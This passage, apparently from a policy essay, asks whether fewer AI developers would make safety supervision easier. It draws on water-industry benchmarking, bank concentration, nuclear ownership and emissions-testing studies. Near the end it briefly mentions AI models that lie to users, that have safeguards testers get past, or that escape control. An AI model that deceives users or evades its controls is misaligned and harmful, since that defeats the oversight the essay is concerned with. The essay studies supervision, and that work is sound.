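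The extra attention also depends on a merged developer taking no more work to inspect than a separate one. If three developers do everything that five did, each group of 20 inspectors has more to examine and the advantage disappears. A merger saves effort only on tasks the agency does once per company, such as learning the company's computer systems. If those tasks take four inspectors per company, five companies leave 40 inspectors for other work and three leave 48, a gain of 20% rather than 67%.

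### Judging a company by its peers

Comparison-based supervision developed as a way to regulate monopolies. If a regulator sets a monopoly's price based on the company's own costs, the company has little reason to cut them, because its price falls whenever its costs do. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed basing each company's price on the costs of identical companies instead.

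Imagine several local monopolies that each spend £100 a year per household. One of them could reduce this to £90 by investing £6. If the regulator set the price at the company's own cost, the price would fall to £90 and the company would lose its £6. If the regulator used the other companies' average cost, the price would stay at £100 and the company would gain £4. The others have the same incentive, so they all invest and the price falls to £90 everywhere. The regulator also pays each company the average amount that the others invested, so none of them loses money.

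Real companies differ, but the method still works if the regulator can observe the differences and adjust for them. It fails if the companies agree to keep their costs high, which is easier for three companies to arrange than for fifteen. The regulator must also be willing to let an inefficient company lose money, even if the public depends on that company.

A safety regulator could use the same idea, but risks are much harder to count than costs. Serious accidents may be so rare that careful and careless companies both have none. If the regulator compared minor incidents instead, a company could look safer by hiding them, and one that published its incidents, as OpenAI did, would look worse. The regulator would do better to compare the results of tests it runs itself.

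### A merger law that protects comparisons

England and Wales privatised their water industry in 1989. Households cannot choose their water company, so the regulator, Ofwat, compares companies to decide how much each may spend and how good its service must be. A merger of two regional monopolies leaves Ofwat with one fewer company to compare, even though it doesn't reduce households' choice.

A special law therefore covers these mergers. If both companies have revenue above £10 million, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must open an in-depth investigation unless it believes that the merger will not harm Ofwat's ability to compare companies or that the benefits to customers outweigh the harm. The companies can avoid the investigation by offering a remedy.

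This test can give a different answer from ordinary merger law. Pennon, which owns South West Water, bought Bristol Water in 2021. The CMA cleared the purchase under ordinary merger law in November, then found in December that it might harm Ofwat's comparisons (*Pennon Group plc / Bristol Water Holdings UK Limited merger inquiry*).

Pennon bought another company, SES Water, in January 2024. The purchase would have reduced the number of comparators from 17 to 16. The CMA's *Completed Acquisition by Pennon Group Plc of Sumisho Osaka Gas Water UK* (2024) explains how the authority assessed the loss of a comparator.

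It began with the statistical models that Ofwat uses to predict what each company needs to spend. Pennon and Ofwat agreed that losing one comparator would make the models at most 5% less precise. But when Pennon's consultants combined the two companies' actual figures and reran the models, the merger seemed to improve them, with margins of error shrinking by 5–10% on average.

The CMA was not persuaded. If two similar companies have very different costs, one of them may be inefficient, or the model may leave out something important. Averaging their costs hides the difference and makes the model look more reliable than it is. When the consultants looked at individual companies instead of the whole industry, the margins of error also grew in more than half of the cases.

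Pennon also argued that the merger would make Ofwat's efficiency target tougher. Its consultants assumed that Ofwat would set the target at the upper quartile, the level that the best quarter of companies reach. Ofwat replied that any improvement came from the formula. With 17 companies, the upper quartile is the fifth-best company. With 16, a common version of the formula puts it a quarter of the way from the fifth-best to the fourth-best. If the fifth-best company spends £100 per household and the fourth-best spends £96, the target falls from £100 to £99, although no company has become more efficient.

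Ofwat pointed out that replacing two companies with their average can never improve the best performance in an industry and may make it worse. It admitted that the risk to its cost target was not high, because SES was small compared with South West Water. But SES was one of the best companies on several measures of service, so without it Ofwat might set lower standards for every company.

In May 2024 the CMA found a realistic prospect that Pennon's merger would cause harm, and too little evidence that benefits to customers would outweigh it. A realistic prospect is a low threshold, and to speed up the case Pennon had already accepted that the merger met it. In 2015, by contrast, the CMA concluded after an in-depth investigation that Pennon's purchase of Bournemouth Water would not damage Ofwat's comparisons enough to matter (Ofwat 2015).

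The CMA approved the SES purchase in June 2024 after Pennon offered to report SES's figures separately, according to The Independent's *Pennon’s £380m SES Water takeover gets green light after competition probe*. In *Our response to CMA’s consultation*, the consumer body CCW supported this remedy because Ofwat could keep making comparisons and customers could see how their own supplier was doing. But separate figures do not make SES independent, and Pennon can introduce the same practices and mistakes in all its companies.

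The CMA also noted that each merger may do more damage than the one before, because fewer companies remain for comparison. The calculation in the inspector example shows how quickly the damage grows for a company outside the merger.

| Independent firms | Comparators for each outside firm | Rise in the benchmark's standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 17 to 16 | 16 to 15 | 3% |
| 5 to 4 | 4 to 3 | 15% |
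| 4 to 3 | 3 to 2 | 22% |
| 3 to 2 | 2 to 1 | 41% |

A merger between two of five AI developers would therefore reduce precision about five times as much as the kind of merger that British law treats as a possible threat to supervision.

### Banks with profits to protect

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks riskier. One theory is that profitable banks are careful because they have more to lose. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to earn a bank's owners $30 million or ruin the bank. If the bank's future profits are worth $100 million, the owners should refuse. If competition has cut their value to $10 million, the gamble is attractive, because depositors or the government would bear most of the other losses.

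The economist Michael Keeley found support for this theory in 1990. Large American banks took more risk after states relaxed their limits on opening branches, which had protected banks from competition. Later studies of the deregulation had conflicting results, and one found that banks lost less on their loans afterwards.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued in 2005 that a lack of competition could make banks riskier. A bank with few rivals can charge businesses more interest, and those businesses may take bigger risks to cover it. More of the bank's borrowers then fail to repay.

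Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2007), in *Bank Concentration and Fragility*, compared 69 countries from 1980 to 1997, which had 47 banking crises in that period. They measured concentration as the share of a country's bank assets held by its three largest banks, and estimated the chance of a crisis in each year after allowing for economic growth, inflation and other conditions. When the largest banks' share was one standard deviation (21 percentage points) higher, the chance of a crisis was about one percentage point lower, a large difference given that the average chance was about 4%.

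Easier supervision does not seem to explain why concentrated banking systems were safer. If it did, the effect should have weakened once the economists accounted for the number of banks and the rules that supervisors enforced, but it did not. The effect disappeared when they accounted for the size of each country's economy, which suggests that concentrated systems were safer because their banks were larger and had spread their loans more widely. AI developers have no close equivalent of this protection, since a fault in a popular model can affect all its customers at once.

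Countries that made it easier to open a bank also had fewer crises, so a lack of competition does not explain the result either. Beck and colleagues call their evidence on causes exploratory. They had only rough measures of how easy banks were to monitor, and their data on regulation came from 1999, after the crises.

The data also end before the 2008 financial crisis. That October, Iceland's three largest banks, whose assets were several times the country's annual output, failed within a week. Iceland's supervisor had few large banks to watch, but they had grown too big and complicated for a small agency. The banks also relied on the same foreign lenders, so they ran out of money together.

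### Fewer owners but the same reactors

When states reformed their electricity markets, utilities whose prices the state controlled sold around half of America's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at the sold reactors and at the others over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed equally for both groups, such as a new federal rule. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales.

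Ownership also became more concentrated. By 2011 the three largest companies controlled more than a third of US nuclear capacity, according to *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011). The paper linked deregulation and consolidation to a 10% rise in operating efficiency, which came mainly from reactors shutting down less often and for less time.

Profit and safety can rise together in this industry because a reactor earns nothing while its owner repairs it or a regulator keeps it closed. Owners have less incentive to keep a plant safe if it is losing money anyway, and Hausman (2014) noted on a London School of Economics blog that some ageing plants might struggle to stay profitable. It is also hard to say how much the number of owners mattered, because prices and management changed at about the same time.

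In a preliminary assessment of how these mergers would affect their work, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2001) expected inspections to work much as before, because the agency judged each plant separately and owners had to report figures for each one every quarter. But a single bad decision at company headquarters, such as investigating the causes of fewer faults, could now affect many reactors. Some owners would also deal with as many as four of the agency's regional offices, so inconsistent enforcement would be easier to notice. Companies had generally managed their mergers well so far, though the agency's experience was limited.

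The NRC kept its comparators because merged utilities continued to run their reactors. If two AI developers merged, they would probably train one leading model instead of two, so a supervisor would lose a model to test as well as a company to compare. The supervisor could ask the merged company to keep two teams and report on them separately, as Pennon does for SES. But if the industry had five developers before the merger, one of the four comparators for each of those teams would be the other team at the same company.

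### When customers want a lenient inspector

Competition can also corrupt inspectors. New York State licenses private garages to test cars for excessive pollution. A garage that illegally passes a car that should fail pleases the owner, who may come back for years of repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 of these garages.

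Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, made garages more lenient, though by less each time. New garages responded most strongly to competition, presumably because they had few regular customers. Competition had a larger effect on the cars whose results were easiest to fake, which points to cheating rather than to cleaner cars in areas with more garages.

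The garages are more like AI evaluators than AI developers, because their customers want to pass. The study by Bennett and colleagues is therefore good evidence for the fear that evaluators would compete by being lenient. To prevent this, the government could use a single evaluator, or keep several and stop developers from choosing between them. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the regulator assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were far less likely to report illegal pollution as legal.

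AI developers face a similar temptation when customers want a less cautious model, as the Defense Department did. Fewer developers would help only if the remaining ones felt able to refuse such requests. When customers cannot tell whether a model is safe, more competition increases the pressure to save money but not the reward for being careful.

### Supervising a small and fast-changing industry

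The Defense Department is already close to the three-firm example, since it can compare each of its main suppliers of classified AI with only two others. The wider American market has a few more developers, but no US regulator has the power to collect comparable safety results from all of them. Congress could copy the British water law and require the antitrust agencies to consider whether a merger would make it harder to compare developers' safety, but that would achieve little until some agency was able to make those comparisons.

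A shortage of experts is the best reason to want fewer developers. METR has six people working inside Anthropic, and equally close supervision of five developers would take 30. Developers also compete to hire these experts. An agency could supervise more developers with the same number of experts by requiring companies to keep test results and incident records in a common format, so that an inspector who had worked at one company could quickly understand another. Naval Reactors manages to supervise its suppliers despite having few to compare, but its technology changes slowly.

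Ofwat's cost models use up to eleven years of data. A supervisor of AI could not rely on such old figures, because companies release new models so often. But frequent releases also make it possible to compare each model with the one before, as OpenAI did before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. This comparison does not require competitors, though it cannot reveal a weakness that the company's models have always had.

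Comparing developers is similarly limited if they all share the same blind spots. Consolidation would then do less harm to comparisons, but only because they were already poor.

Larger companies may also have more political influence, which could cancel the benefit of closer inspection. Inspectors who find a serious fault achieve little if the government is reluctant to punish one of its last few suppliers. Smaller companies can lobby together, but they are less likely to agree, since a rule that burdens one may help another. In banking, however, Beck and colleagues found no sign that large banks had distorted public policy in ways that made crises more likely.

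### When one failure harms everyone

Comparing companies helps a supervisor find the worst one and push it to improve. This is reasonable when the public can tolerate that company's mistakes in the meantime. A badly run water company mostly harms its own customers, but an AI model that escapes control or helps someone make a biological weapon could kill people who have never used it. Each additional developer therefore adds another chance of disaster.

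Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of causing such a disaster over some period, independently of the others. The chance of at least one is:

Three developers: 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Five developers: 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Five developers would be as safe as three only if better comparisons and other competitive checks reduced the risk from each to about 3%. But if consolidation made the three remaining developers careless and raised the risk from each above about 8%, five would be safer even without any improvement. Nobody can measure these risks accurately enough to say which outcome is more likely, and racing could change them too. If the developers shared the same faults, their failures would not be independent, and the two extra developers would add less risk than calculated here.

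A supervisor could compare developers on faults that are common enough to count, such as how often a model lies to users or how long testers need to get past its safeguards. For dangers where even one failure would be too many, it could instead set a fixed limit and have its inspectors enforce it. A fixed limit works equally well with one developer or ten, so consolidation would do less damage to this part of the supervisor's work. But the supervisor can't set a limit without a reliable way to measure the danger. Until evaluators have one for loss of control, comparisons will remain useful for the worst dangers too.
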